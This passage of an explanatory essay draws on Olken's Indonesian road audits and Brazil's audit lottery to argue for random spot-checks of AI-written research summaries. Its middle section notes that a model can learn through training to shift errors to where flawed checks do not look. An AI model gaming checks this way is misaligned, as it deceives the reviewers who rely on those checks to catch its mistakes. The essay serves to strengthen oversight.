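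The auditors also didn't look at who got the jobs. In audited villages, households related to village officials were eight percentage points more likely to have someone in paid work on the project, and those related to the head of the project were 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of all households had someone in such work. Officials may have replaced theft with favours for their families, or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do the work well. Olken leans towards favouritism, partly because people with many social ties but no family connection did not get significantly more of the jobs. He does not consider the question settled.

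Olken also tried having villagers do the checking. In some villages, the researchers distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the public meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. Attendance rose by about 40%. The next table shows the share of reported spending that was missing.

| Villages | Road materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra audit | 24% | 31% |
| Certain audit | 16% | 23% |
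| No invitations | 21% | 37% |
| Invitations | 22% | 18% |

The separate figures for materials and labour are imprecise, and only the fall in missing labour costs after the invitations reaches or approaches statistical significance, depending on the analysis. The pattern is plausible, though, because villagers cared about their own wages and so asked about those rather than about materials. Total missing spending hardly changed because materials made up most of the cost. Readers of a summary may similarly check the studies that concern them personally, which are not necessarily the ones that determine whether the reported majority is real.

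Who distributes the checking materials can matter too. In a third group of villages, the invitations came with anonymous comment forms. The forms reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out, because village officials could otherwise steer them to their supporters.

Later evidence from Brazil, where the government selected municipalities for audit by public lottery, supports the main result. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the study covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Because some municipalities were audited more than once, researchers could see whether an earlier audit had made a difference. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, concludes that the audits reduced corruption in the long run. Displacement is a concern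 in Brazil as well. *The Dark Side of the Contract* investigates whether audits drive government suppliers to places where officials will still deal with them, possibly taking corruption along.

### From officials to AI tools

Zou and Olken could detect these responses only because they had a second source that the official check did not use. The EPA's monitors could not have revealed the pollution on the other five days, and the auditors' reports would not have shown the extra jobs for relatives. An organisation that spot-checks AI summaries can use the occasional full reviews suggested earlier, ideally unannounced, as its second source.

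Errors tend to move to where nobody checks, and this is the part of the field evidence most likely to apply to AI systems. It happens only if a check reliably misses something and the summaries can change in response. Officials adapted by reading a calendar or knowing what auditors look for, and a model can adapt through training, as in the experiments where flawed checks rewarded one kind of wrong answer.

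The sizes of these effects don't apply to summaries written by models. A 1.6% rise in pollution reflects how easily factories and drivers can change their behaviour for a day, which is unrelated to how easily a model can leave out a study.

Announcing a check also affects people and models differently. The Indonesian officials stole less as soon as they expected an audit, but announcing a check without carrying it out does not change a model's parameters. Telling a model that someone will check its sources might still affect what it writes in that session, though the trading experiment described earlier left this unclear.

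The company that sells the tool is more like the village officials, because it can lose customers or face a lawsuit, and it decides what to reward in training. But users put pressure on it only if they find errors and complain, and at a click rate of 1% most errors will go unreported. A hospital or ministry that buys the tool for thousands of employees is in a better position, because it can pay a few people to check a random sample of everyone's summaries and report the results to the company.

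### Letting chance choose the sources

A reader doesn't need special software to choose sources at random. A spreadsheet is enough:

1. Save a copy of the source table and give each entry a number.
2. Put a random number next to each entry, freeze the numbers so that they don't change, and sort by them.
3. Check the entries at the top of the sorted list, in order, until reaching the number of checks planned in advance.

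The reader has to keep the first draw, even if it is full of tedious papers. The hardest part is not swapping a paywalled paper for the next free one. If 40 of the 60 studies are paywalled and the reader replaces every one that comes up, the sample covers only the 20 free studies, and the reader learns nothing about the other 40. It is better to try a library or write to the study's authors, and to record any paper that remains out of reach as unchecked. If three of twelve drawn papers remain unchecked and the other nine show no errors, the reader has nine clean checks of the studies they can get, not twelve clean checks of the whole list.

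Asking the AI tool that wrote the summary to pick a few sources at random undermines the check, because the tool then determines which sources the reader examines. The reader should instead pick them using dice, a spreadsheet or a separate program.

Software could make the process quicker by saving the table, drawing the entries to check and opening each source next to the summary's claims about it. It might also get more people to check. On computers, Wikipedia readers hovered over a footnote in 1.4% of page views, more than twice as often as they clicked on a reference, and the students in Ouyang and Narechania's study also hovered more than they clicked. People seem more willing to look at evidence that appears where they are already reading. But the program should show the whole paper, not just a passage the summarizer selected.

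Olken's study of road projects and Brazil's audit lottery show that random selection is practical on a large scale. Neither compared it with letting checkers choose what to check, and none of the studies of readers did either.

Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could plant 12 misreported studies among the 40 hardest to open in a list of 60, provide library access, and ask each reader to make 12 checks. Half the readers would choose their own sources and half would get a random draw. If the readers who chose made 90% of their checks on the 20 easiest studies to open, and everyone noticed 60% of the errors they came across, about 20% of the choosers would find at least one error, compared with 78% of the random-draw group. A few dozen readers would be enough to detect a difference that large. The researchers should also count how many people in each group finish all 12 checks,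 because a random draw includes more hard-to-open papers and some readers will give up.
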